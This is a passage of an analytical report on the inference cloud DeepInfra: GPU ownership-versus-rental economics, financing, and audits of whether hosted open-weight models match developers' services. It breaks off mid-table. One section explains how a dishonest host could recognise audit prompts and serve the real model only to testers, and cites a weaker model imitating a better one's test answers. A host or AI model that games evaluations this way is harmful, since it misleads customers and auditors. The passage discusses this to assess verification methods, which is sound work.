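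The $0.47 has to cover power, space, maintenance and DeepInfra's management fee. Toronto's 1.7 megawatts is up to 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs up to $0.17 an hour, leaving about $0.30 for the rest. Power and space are therefore a small part of the total, and owning the buildings wouldn't save DeepInfra much.

How long the owner expects to use the GPU matters far more, because depreciation spreads the purchase price over that period. If the owner writes off an equal amount each year and the GPU is worth nothing at the end, a B300 costs $2.99 an hour over three years, $1.98 over five and $1.73 over six.

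For comparison, DeepInfra charged $5.89 an hour in November 2026 to rent a B300 with no commitment.

### From hours to tokens

An hourly cost turns into a cost per token like this:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the GPU's capacity that does paid work. Suppose a B300 produces 2,000 tokens a second when fully busy, about half the peak SemiAnalysis recorded for GLM-5 on a B200. At 50% utilisation it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour. An owned GPU with a five-year life costs $1.98 an hour, or $0.55 per million tokens. A rented one costs $1.64 per million tokens if the company pays for it around the clock.

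The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Its three-year rental price is an estimate. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, which sells GPU price data, puts the hourly price of a three-year B300 contract at 60.9% of the one-month rate. Applying that ratio to $5.89 gives $3.59. Ornn's ratios are indicative, and nobody is obliged to trade at the prices they imply.

| B300 | Per hour | 25% utilisation | 50% | 75% | 100% |
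|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, 3-year life | $2.99 | $1.66 | $0.83 | $0.55 | $0.42 |
| Owned, 5-year life | $1.98 | $1.10 | $0.55 | $0.37 | $0.28 |
| Owned, 6-year life | $1.73 | $0.96 | $0.48 | $0.32 | $0.24 |
| Rented on a 3-year contract | $3.59 | $1.99 | $1.00 | $0.66 | $0.50 |
| Rented at the no-commitment price, all hours | $5.89 | $3.27 | $1.64 | $1.09 | $0.82 |

Raising a GPU's utilisation lowers the cost per token more than extending its life. Going from 25% to 75% utilisation cuts the cost by two-thirds, while using the GPU for six years instead of three cuts it by 42%.

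The gap between owning and renting also shrinks a lot when the renter commits for as long as the owner. Over three years, owning saves about 17% compared with the long rental, and the owner still has the machine at the end. Most of the apparent saving over the $5.89 price comes from the long commitment rather than from ownership.

### Where is the break-even?

If a company pays for every hour either way, utilisation affects both costs equally and the cheaper hour always wins. Utilisation only decides the matter when the renter can hand the GPU back and stop paying. Then

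break-even utilisation = hourly cost of owning ÷ hourly rental price

With a three-year life and a rent of $5.89, a GPU is cheaper to own than to rent if it is busy more than 51% of the time. The next table also shows the break-even point at DeepInfra's August price of $4.89 and at a price 57% below November's, for reasons explained later.

| Rental price per hour | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
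|---|---|---|---|
| $2.53 | never | 78% | 68% |
| $4.89 | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| $5.89 | 51% | 34% | 29% |

The rule applies to each GPU separately, so a company can own some and rent others. Suppose its traffic needs 100 GPUs all day, another 100 for 12 hours a day and a further 100 for four hours. It should own the first hundred. The second hundred, at 50% utilisation, is close to break-even on a three-year life and clearly worth owning on a five-year one. It should rent the last hundred, which would be busy only 17% of the time.

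Renting for four hours a day is harder than it sounds, because a large model takes time to load and, during a shortage, there may be no GPUs to rent at the busiest hour. An owner can instead buy enough GPUs for the peak and fill the quiet hours with lower-priced work. DeepInfra's 20% discount for requests that can wait is one way to fill those hours, and renting out spare GPUs is another.

A company past this break-even can still lose money, because owning and renting could both cost more than customers will pay. If the tokens in the example sold for 50 cents per million, an owner would need 83% utilisation to cover its costs with a three-year hardware life, and 55% with a five-year one. A company renting at $5.89 would lose money even at 100% utilisation.

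DeepInfra hasn't published its utilisation, but Ornn's figures give an idea of how far a real service falls short of full use. Ornn's full-use case assumes that the GPUs always have work waiting and never need to hold capacity in reserve, while its base case allows for customers who expect a prompt reply. Across four types of GPU and two models, the base case costs 2.4 to 3.1 times as much per token. The range is rough because some of the figures combine different test setups or rely on estimates, but it suggests that utilisation well below 50% of the theoretical maximum is normal.

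Idle time can also make owning GPUs the more expensive choice for a customer thinking of leaving an inference cloud. Peng and colleagues estimated that running GLM on Pegatron's own Blackwell GPUs would cost 40.1% less in total than using Claude's API if other users shared the GPUs, but 43.8% more if the GPUs were reserved for the one developer they studied. These totals include the developer's working time, so this isn't purely a hardware comparison.

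### Rents rose in 2026

The break-even for owning GPUs falls when rents rise, and 2026 was a good year to own them. *Runpod hits $1bn valuation on $100M raise* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that the GPU shortage was, by some accounts, worse than in 2023. Borisov told Future Ventures that DeepInfra's traffic had roughly quadrupled in four months and that its problem was getting hardware, not finding customers. Some customers willing to pay less per token were losing out to those willing to pay more.

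Every type of GPU in Ornn's price series cost more to rent in October than in January, according to *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Sternstein, 2026). That includes the A100, which NVIDIA announced in 2020. Between March and September, the A100's spot price increased 20% and the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%.

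The level of rents is harder to establish than their direction. The cloud company Verda charged $11.69 an hour for a B300 in a cluster in July 2026. In November 2025, when it was called DataCrunch, it charged $4.95 for a B300 in a single machine. A cluster includes a fast network between machines, so the two prices don't show how much rents rose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $10.85 for a B300 on 28 November, nearly twice what DeepInfra was charging.

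List prices can also be well above what people pay. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). DeepInfra's $5.89 is therefore a cautious price to compare against. At $10.85, owning would break even at 28% utilisation if the hardware lasts three years and at 18% if it lasts five.

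An owner's costs stay the same when rents go up. Between August and November, DeepInfra's B300 rental price rose by 20%. A rival that rented its GPUs month by month at similar prices would have had to raise its token prices, accept lower profits or stop serving some customers. An owner could have held its prices and taken those customers. Sacra makes roughly this point when it says ownership gives DeepInfra more room to price aggressively.

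But when DeepInfra uses its own GPU to generate tokens, it gives up the $5.89 an hour it could get by renting that GPU out. In the worked example, the company would have to sell a fully busy GPU's tokens for more than $0.82 per million to earn more than it would from renting. High rents make owning GPUs more profitable, but they don't necessarily give the owner a reason to sell tokens cheaply. DeepInfra may still do so to win customers it hopes to keep.

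### Control, and the lesson from imo

Borisov also argues that ownership gives a company more control. An owner can choose the chips, arrange the servers and build the network for inference alone, while a renter has to take what the provider bought, often with training in mind. Borisov expects inference and training hardware to diverge further, so a company that uses one design for both would do neither well. This is reasonable, but a large renter can also negotiate over the design, and DeepInfra hasn't shown how much its own designs save.

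Borisov also says Snapchat had perhaps twice as many users as imo but spent more than ten times as much on cloud services. He attributes this to Amazon's cloud bandwidth prices, which he says were too high to make free video calls affordable.

That saving hardly applies to tokens. DeepInfra's 8.3 million tokens a second come to around 30 megabytes of text, which a single ordinary server connection could carry. An inference cloud has to save money on the GPUs instead.

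### How long does a GPU stay useful?

GPUs rarely wear out before their owners want to replace them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google retired its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. The Delta research cluster ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators had to replace six of them, which works out to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year.

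Other writers, including McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, give a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions to the job, many of which a restart would fix, rather than dead GPUs. Delta's operators counted replacements, so their rate is the better guide to how long a GPU lasts, although it covers only five months of H100 data and two years would be more convincing.

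Obsolescence is the bigger worry, because new chips make tokens more cheaply, which reduces what old chips can earn. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, cites SemiAnalysis figures in which the H100 spot price fell about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025. A company that bought H100s at the start of that period and assumed steady earnings for six years would have been badly wrong by the second year.

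Prices have since recovered. Sternstein compared October's rents with what they would be if each GPU had lost value evenly over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher. But rents for A100s and H100s had been below that level for longer than they had been above it. Sternstein dates the real surge to April 2026, and six months of shortage is weak evidence of what rents will be over the next five years.

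Ornn's long-term prices imply, as a rough forecast, that a B300 will rent for 43% of its current price in its fourth and fifth years. The H100's rental price fell by the same 57%, but faster. A 57% drop from $5.89 an hour gives $2.53, the lowest price in the break-even table.

At $2.53 an hour, the GPU would still earn far more than its running cost of $0.47 an hour. Two more years of constant rental would bring in about $36,000 after expenses, more than half the hardware's original price. Keeping the GPU running would make sense, and writing it off after three years would be too pessimistic. But if rents fall to $2.53 within a year or two, a company that bought at today's prices will have paid far more than one that waited.

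How well an old GPU competes with newer ones depends on the model it runs. Ornn estimated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, at $0.12 per million output tokens on a fully used rented A100 and $0.27 on an H100. The test setups differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An inference cloud with a catalogue as varied as DeepInfra's can move older chips to smaller models, which a company serving only the newest large model can't do.

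An owner may also have reason to replace an old GPU that is still profitable. If a data centre has no spare power, keeping an A100 means not installing a newer chip that could make many more tokens with the same electricity.

### How many GPUs can $107 million buy?

At $66,000 each, including servers and networking, $107 million would buy about 1,600 B300 GPUs, or 200 eight-GPU servers. If DeepInfra also kept enough money for a year of running costs, it could buy about 1,500 GPUs. Paying cash for Toronto's 1,000 GPUs would cost about $66 million, more than 60% of the round.

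DeepInfra could buy more GPUs by borrowing against them. If it matched each dollar of the round with a dollar of debt, it could buy about 3,200.

The DeepCluster prices exclude interest. Borrowing the full price of a B300 and repaying it over five years adds about $0.28 an hour at 6.78%, or about $0.51 at an assumed 12%. This raises the hourly cost of owning over five years from $1.98 to $2.26 or $2.49, and the break-even utilisation at a rent of $5.89 from 34% to 38% or 42%. If rents fall to $2.53, owning has almost no advantage over renting for a borrower paying 12%.

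Lambda, a larger GPU cloud, got the lower rate on a $1.0 billion loan on 1 October 2026. According to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026), the rating agency Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade. Lambda had already signed two financially strong customers for the GPUs, so the lenders relied more on those contracts than on the resale value of the chips.

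DeepInfra's main business has no such contracts, because customers pay per token and can leave at any time. It would probably have to pay more to borrow, and in a bad market it might not find a lender at all. Lambda got a loan in October. Elon Musk's claim later that month that lenders had almost completely cut off companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue was therefore an exaggeration, at least for companies with strong contracts. But Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) also describes a difficult market, and reports that the GPU cloud Nebius took a 364-day loan that it will soon have to replace. Interest rates were rising too, as The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported.

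Lenders are cautious partly because used GPUs are awkward collateral. McNulty's example is a $5 billion loan to Musk's company xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its data centre near Memphis and rent it out, but they wouldn't have the engineers who know how to keep such a huge cluster running. A few hundred standard servers in a colocation site would be easier to take over, which may help a company of DeepInfra's size.

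Debt also makes it harder to recover from a bad purchase. If DeepInfra borrowed $107 million at 12% over five years, it would have to repay about $29 million a year. Its total revenue in May 2026 was probably running at $15 million to $60 million a year, and the new GPUs would have to bring in enough extra revenue to cover the repayments. DeepInfra might also be unable to sell the GPUs. Cape Fear Advisors found that loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid the borrowers to sell their GPUs in the normal course of business.

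### DeepCluster moves the risk to the customer

DeepCluster lets DeepInfra expand without paying for the GPUs. The customer pays about $17 million for the hardware in the smallest cluster, based on the $66,000 estimate. The customer loses that money if its product fails and the GPUs sit idle. It also loses if a new chip makes the B300 obsolete, and benefits if rents stay high.

DeepInfra advertises savings of 54% over three years and 70% over five, compared with a public cloud at $6.50 an hour. The arithmetic is right, but hardly anyone who needs 256 GPUs for three years would pay the no-commitment price for every hour. With Ornn's ratios, a long rental would cost about $3.96 an hour over three years or $3.50 over five, which would reduce DeepCluster's saving to 24% or 43%. That is still a good saving, but it excludes interest and storage. It also excludes what the GPUs are worth at the end,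 which would increase the saving.

The cluster is cheaper than renting by the hour at $6.50 only if the customer keeps it busy for at least 46% of a three-year term or 30% of a five-year one. Training runs and steady inference can easily keep it that busy. A company that isn't sure what it will need in 2029 would be safer with a shorter commitment, even at twice the hourly price.

DeepInfra offers a B300 for $1.98 an hour when someone else pays for the GPU, compared with the $5.89 it can charge to rent one out. At the lower price, it gives up most of the profit from high rents, but it needs no loan and takes no loss if rents collapse. The advertised price may be out of date, since DeepInfra gives each customer a separate quote for the hardware.

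DeepInfra probably earns little from a cluster. The $0.47 running cost comes to about $1 million a year for 256 GPUs, and much of that pays for power and space. Unless DeepInfra also earns a margin on the hardware, it would need several large clusters before the fees made much difference to a company that had just raised $107 million.

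## Does a model behave the same on DeepInfra as on its maker's service?

The cost comparisons so far assume that a token from DeepInfra is as good as one from the model's developer. Independent tests suggest that DeepInfra serves the models it names. They also show differences from the developers' services, as they do for almost every host. Many of these differences probably don't matter to customers, but some do. In November 2025, for example, 13% of the tool calls that one model made on DeepInfra were malformed.

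### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even a single host can give different answers to the same prompt. GPUs round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Occasionally the difference changes the next token, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. A customer therefore can't check a host by comparing answers word for word.

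Hosts also make choices with larger effects, such as how many bits to use for the weights. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that DeepInfra used four bits for GLM-4.6, eight for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, and 16 for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 12B. Using eight bits seems to do little harm. Engineers from 15 organisations tested the open-weight model Apertus 1.5 before its release and found eight-bit versions "near-lossless", according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

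Four bits is riskier, but sometimes the developer's own version is four-bit. Moonshot released K2 Thinking and K2.6 in the four-bit INT4 format, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. NVIDIA offers K2.6 in NVFP4 instead, with an eight-bit KV cache, so two hosts could pick different versions and both fairly say they were running K2.6. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the model on the SGLang serving software, warns that an eight-bit cache slightly reduces accuracy.

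The chat template can also cause differences. A model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends, and the template defines how to produce that text. If a host uses an old template or adds its own instructions, the model gets a different prompt from the one the customer expected. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a scan of 75 hosted open-weight models in which 44% departed from the official template.

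Results also depend on the settings for choosing each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature setting controls how often the software picks an unlikely one. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many reports of poor K2 Thinking scores to wrong settings of this kind. Hosts also differ on whether a model reasons before it answers. Parikh sent the same questions to 15 hosted versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash without choosing a reasoning setting. Eleven reasoned almost every time, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls.

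When an agent uses a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text, which the host's software has to recognise and turn into a tool call. Models use different formats, so the operator has to switch on the right parser for each one. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports running a Kimi K2 model on the serving program vLLM and at first getting "shockingly different" results from Moonshot's API, which had made no formatting errors in 1,286 tool calls.

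Developers' own services can also go wrong. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It sometimes stopped the model from choosing the most likely token, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.

### Choice, mistake or substitution?

From the outside, a host's honest mistake can look the same as a deliberate switch to a cheaper model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish several possibilities in *Ventor-QTest*. A host might run the right weights with different software, use fewer bits per number without saying so, or have a few bad servers among many good ones. It might also sell a different model under the advertised name, or make that switch only when it thinks nobody is testing.

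A host's choice of precision is legitimate if the host discloses it. DeepInfra states that its GLM-4.6 uses four bits, so a customer who wants eight can go elsewhere. A host that advertises eight bits and serves four misleads its customers, even if they never notice a difference.

Some services substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One that sold access to GPT-5 returned answers matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

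It seems much rarer among the hosts on OpenRouter. Parikh tested them by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also tends to repeat some less common ones, such as "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched new sets of answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

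In the DeepInfra test, Parikh hid the names of ten models behind random codes and wrote down the guesses before checking them. All ten guesses were right when the test used nearly all of its 96 questions, and eight were right when it used only the best 20. In one of the two misses, the true model was a very close second.

This is good evidence against crude substitution, though ten models is a small sample. Parikh collected the reference answers through OpenRouter without recording the host, so some may have come from DeepInfra, which would make a match easier. The test also only finds the closest of 94 models, so a slightly damaged copy of Llama would still be identified as Llama.

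In a wider audit in October 2026, 92 of 96 hosted models on OpenRouter matched their names. One of the four exceptions was clearly a substitution. The host advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but the model's replies identified it as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. The paper doesn't name the host. Another exception was Mistral's own API, so even a developer's service isn't always a perfect reference for its model.

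### Moonshot's tool-call test

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is the most detailed public comparison of DeepInfra with a developer's own service. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot published results for two models, K2-0905 and the newer K2 Thinking. It sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from its own API.

In each request, the model had to decide whether to call a tool. Moonshot's main measure, F1, shows how well a host's decisions match the official ones. If B is the number of requests in which both called a tool, H the number in which only the host did, and M the number in which only Moonshot's API did, then

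precision = B ÷ (B + H)

recall = B ÷ (B + M)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score isn't realistic, because the model makes some of these decisions partly at random. When Moonshot tested its own API again, the API averaged 84% on K2-0905 and 76% on K2 Thinking. Moonshot set the pass marks a little lower, at 80% and 73%.

F1 mainly detects models that call tools far too often or too rarely. K2 Thinking scored 68.1% on the host Chutes, where it called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's API. K2-0905 scored 50.6% on Nebius, where it made about half as many calls as it should have. DeepInfra appears to have passed the test with both models. Moonshot published exact scores only for the hosts that failed, and gave a shared minimum score for the rest.

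The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that follow the tool's specification, with the right fields and data types. Moonshot set no pass mark for it. The table shows valid calls out of all calls for some of the hosts, and for Moonshot's own tests of vLLM and SGLang.

| Host or software | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 of 1,274 (100%) | 1,958 of 1,958 (100%) |
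| Fireworks | 1,453 of 1,453 (100%) | 1,703 of 1,703 (100%) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 of 1,365 (100%) | 1,800 of 2,071 (86.9%) |
| SiliconFlow | 1,302 of 1,305 (99.8%) | 2,097 of 2,119 (99.0%) |
| AtlasCloud | 925 of 1,277 (72.4%) | 1,798 of 1,878 (95.7%) |
| Together | 911 of 1,266 (72.0%) | 1,602 of 1,893 (84.6%) |
| vLLM | 1,007 of 1,325 (76.0%) | 1,856 of 2,128 (87.2%) |
| SGLang | 928 of 1,269 (73.1%) | 1,790 of 1,874 (95.5%) |

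DeepInfra was one of five outside hosts with a perfect score on K2-0905, but came eighth of eleven on K2 Thinking. Google's cloud did slightly worse, at 85.8%.

A 13% failure rate is a problem for agents. If each tool call fails independently, an agent that makes ten calls has only a 25% chance that all of them will be valid. Many agent programs can catch the error and ask the model to try again, so the usual result is probably extra time and tokens rather than a failed task.

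The cause was probably software. Language models can't guarantee correct formatting on their own, so Moonshot advises hosts to use guided encoding, which blocks any token that would break the tool's specification. DeepInfra's perfect score on K2-0905 suggests that it used something like this for the older model but not yet for the new one. Its K2 Thinking score also nearly matches the one Moonshot got from vLLM, which suggests a weakness in common serving software rather than damage to the weights. DeepInfra hasn't confirmed this explanation.

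Moonshot also found that when the labels identifying earlier tool calls are in the wrong format, Kimi can write a new call that the software can't read. Moonshot's API corrects the labels before passing them to the model. A host that passes on the customer's text unchanged can get worse results even if it hasn't changed the model.

Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it tests, and it used the results as advertising. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it wrote that the official API gives a "major performance boost" for tool calls. But Moonshot gave several competitors perfect scores, and it published the test program and half of the requests so others can check its work. A more important limitation is that the test measures only whether the model called a tool and whether the call was well formed, so a well-formed call to the wrong tool still counts as valid.

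Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside K2.6. It first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition maths, tool calls and programming. The maths problems need very long answers, which can reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full test takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own API and so doesn't show whether DeepInfra has improved since November 2025.

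### An old template for Llama 3.1

Also in November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a copy they ran themselves. They asked each host to answer 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which means always choosing the most likely token. They then fed the answers through their own copy. Before turning its preferences into probabilities, a model gives each possible token a raw score, and the researchers used those scores to calculate

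divergence = score of the copy's top choice − score of the host's token

The result is zero when the host and the copy choose the same token, and grows as the host's choice becomes less likely under the copy. The researchers capped extreme values and averaged over about 500,000 tokens per host. For comparison, they ran the same test on their own copies with eight-bit weights, four-bit weights, or an eight-bit cache.

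Groq scored between the 16-bit copy and the copy with an eight-bit cache. SiliconFlow advertised eight-bit weights and scored about as expected. DeepInfra, Cerebras and Hyperbolic diverged more.

The researchers found from the answers that DeepInfra and Cerebras were both using an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They thought this "likely accounts for a substantial fraction" of the divergence, but didn't measure how much. Running the same prompts on their own copy of the model with the old template would have helped separate the template's effect from other causes, such as heavier quantization. The study is therefore evidence that DeepInfra ran the model differently, but the researchers warn against reading the scores as a ranking of quality.

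Customers can sometimes spot this kind of difference on their bills. Hosts of the same model split text into tokens the same way, so the same message should be billed as the same number of input tokens everywhere. Parikh found three hosts of Llama 3.3 70B that billed 25 more tokens than the others for an identical message. The extra tokens must come from a different template or from added instructions. This check can miss added text, because a host can leave it off the bill. Several GPT-5 models gave the current date even though the bill showed no tokens for supplying it.

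### Testing a host with queries alone

Customers can't inspect a host's GPUs, so researchers have developed tests that rely mainly on the answers a host returns. The tests differ in how much they depend on a trusted reference and which kinds of changes they can detect.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the rank-based uniformity test, which needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the host and about 100 from the copy, scores each answer by the probability the copy assigns to its tokens, and records the rank of the host's answer. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, too many high or low ranks suggest that something has changed.

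This test uses ordinary prompts, so it's hard for a host to recognise. A typical run takes 100 queries to the host and 10,000 answers from the copy. The test can't reliably distinguish an eight-bit model from the original, and it can also flag a harmless change as a serious one. Parikh cites a finding that it rejected genuine models 53% of the time when the host had added instructions to the prompt.

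Ventor-QTest, from Tencent, needs no local copy, as long as the developer's API reveals the model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to pick a digit at random, sometimes with stated odds. They sent 12 such prompts 50 times each to DeepSeek's own service and six other hosts. They then compared how often each digit came up with the probabilities from DeepSeek's API. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

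D = sum over all answers of q × ln(q ÷ p)

where q is how often the host gives an answer and p is the official probability. They averaged this over the prompts and subtracted the amount expected by chance. Zero means no detectable difference. The 600 queries for one host cost about a third of a cent.

Wu and colleagues also tested all seven services on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent works on a computer's command line.

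| Service | Divergence | Tasks passed, of 89 | Tasks ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 48 | 22 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 46 | 23 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 33 | 48 |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 53 | 14 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 38 | 32 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 52 | 22 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 45 | 26 |

DeepInfra was the closest of the six other hosts to the official service, although its lead over DigitalOcean is too small to mean much. Its divergence of 0.119 is still far more than chance would produce. In a choice between two digits, that is the difference between picking each half the time and picking one of them 74% of the time. DeepInfra declared that it served this model at eight-bit precision, which may explain part of the difference, but the test can't identify a cause.

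The difference had little visible effect on real work. DeepInfra passed two fewer tasks than DeepSeek, a gap that could easily be luck with only 89 tasks. Aliyun diverged almost five times as much as DeepInfra and passed one task fewer. Two hosts passed more tasks than the official service. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%.

An average can hide occasional bad runs, so Wu and colleagues also collected 20 long sequences from each service and measured how far each one drifted from the official model's predictions. DeepInfra's typical and worst runs drifted about as far as DeepSeek's. DigitalOcean's worst run drifted 70% further, and the service did particularly badly on long tasks. But 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slowness may explain more of them than any change in the model.

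Zhang and colleagues' test, IRIS, also prompts models for random numbers, such as a string of eight digits. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and the patterns in their answers differ from model to model. IRIS uses a classifier trained on these patterns, such as how often digits repeat, to identify the model. It can also detect a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In trials that mixed real answers from two models, IRIS needed 80 queries to detect 85% of cases in which a substitute handled 30% of requests, with false alarms in under 2% of cases with no substitute. Those results exclude pairs of models too similar to tell apart.

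Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare hosts of the same open-weight model, and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs, including all eight that involved DeepInfra. The table shows how well IRIS separated the hosts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and DeepInfra's format | Compared with | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight bits | Together, eight bits | 0.67 |
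| Llama 3.3 70B, eight bits | Novita, 16 bits | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight bits | WandB, 16 bits | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3, four bits | Novita, eight bits | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, four bits | StreamLake, format unknown | 0.97 |
| Mistral Nemo, eight bits | Mistral, format unknown | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo, eight bits | Novita, eight bits | 0.84 |
| Mistral Nemo, eight bits | DekaLLM, eight bits | 1.00 |

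DeepInfra's four-bit version of DeepSeek V3 stood out, while Novita and StreamLake were much harder to tell apart, at 0.67. The four-bit format is the likely cause, although Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate its effect. Software differences can have just as large an effect, since two hosts that both advertised eight-bit versions of Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable. DeepInfra was closer to Mistral's own service than the other two hosts of that model were.

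None of this shows that DeepInfra's answers were worse. Asking for random digits is a good way to reveal small changes in probabilities, but a customer who wants a summary or a working program may never notice them.

### Why a host could pass and still cheat

A dishonest host could send any request that resembles a test to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The IRIS prompts would be easy to spot because hardly any ordinary customer asks for exactly eight random digits. Half of Moonshot's tool-call requests are public, so a host could keep a list of them. Secret questions help for a while, but the host sees every question when it arrives and can learn what the tests look like. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a better one's answers to test questions.

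The Llama 3.1 audit has a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could serve the real model only at temperature zero, because testers use this setting and most customers don't. They propose that the host and tester share the random seed, the number that determines the outcome of every random choice. The tester can then replay ordinary requests and should get the same token more than 98% of the time. In their experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect four-bit weights reliably. However, the host would have to accept seeds and reveal how it picks tokens, and the researchers haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, which DeepInfra uses.

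Nothing in these studies suggests that DeepInfra treats tests differently from other traffic. Doing so would also be a considerable risk, because its customers can leave by changing a few lines of code.

A customer's own tasks are harder for a host to recognise than any published test, and they measure what the customer cares about. Sending the same sample of real requests to DeepInfra and to the developer's API on several days would catch most problems that matter. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes an automated version that approves hosts separately for each kind of task and keeps checking them. In a live trial, it moved traffic from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed.

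Answer quality is still hard to compare across hosts. The Apertus team measured the speed of its 70-billion-parameter model at five hosts in September 2026 but couldn't finish comparing answer quality. Most of its tests needed the model's probabilities, several hosts didn't offer the necessary interface, and request limits slowed down the rest.

### Speed and reliability

Two hosts can also run a model equally well and still provide very different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes traffic among them. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, but they differed much more in speed, maximum prompt length and error handling.

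Some hosts answered more than a million calls with fewer than 0.3% of them slow, while others with less traffic were slow on nearly 5%. The researchers didn't publish the threshold for a slow response, so the rates are useful only for comparing hosts within the study. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave about 90% more tokens per second than using DeepSeek's own service. For Qwen3-32B, it cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests by 37.8% compared with official prices. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were equally good in either comparison.

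Uptime figures don't capture some errors. Some hosts returned an empty reply or an error message in a response marked as successful, which a customer's program could mistake for a real answer. Some hosts also had a lower maximum prompt length than others for the same model, so they can't be used for tasks that need the full length.

Several of the researchers work for QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. A business that routes requests among hosts benefits if customers believe hosts vary a lot and are hard to choose between. The finding is still plausible, since Wu and colleagues also saw large differences in errors and timeouts. But about 89% of the requests came from within China, so the slow rates are weak evidence of what DeepInfra's mostly Western customers would experience.

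In Terminal-Bench runs, 23 tasks ended in an error or timeout on DeepInfra, compared with 22 on DeepSeek's service and 48 on DigitalOcean. This is a small check on reliability, covering one model over less than two days in August 2026. Li and colleagues found that hosts often got faster in the weeks after they added a model, so even careful measurements soon go out of date.

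## What happens to customers' data, and who limits misuse?

Customers send DeepInfra confidential text, such as contracts, source code and private chats. In the Series B post, Kanapin promised them "zero data retention". The binding commitment is in DeepInfra's *Terms of Service*, last changed on 15 October 2026. The company agrees not to store or log customers' inputs or the models' outputs for longer than it takes to process the request and return the answer. It also agrees not to sell the data or train models on it, except when training is the service it provides, such as fine-tuning a model for a customer.

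The promise has exceptions and covers only the models that DeepInfra runs itself. The table combines the terms with the *Data privacy* page of DeepInfra's documentation.

| Data | How long DeepInfra keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Until it returns the answer |
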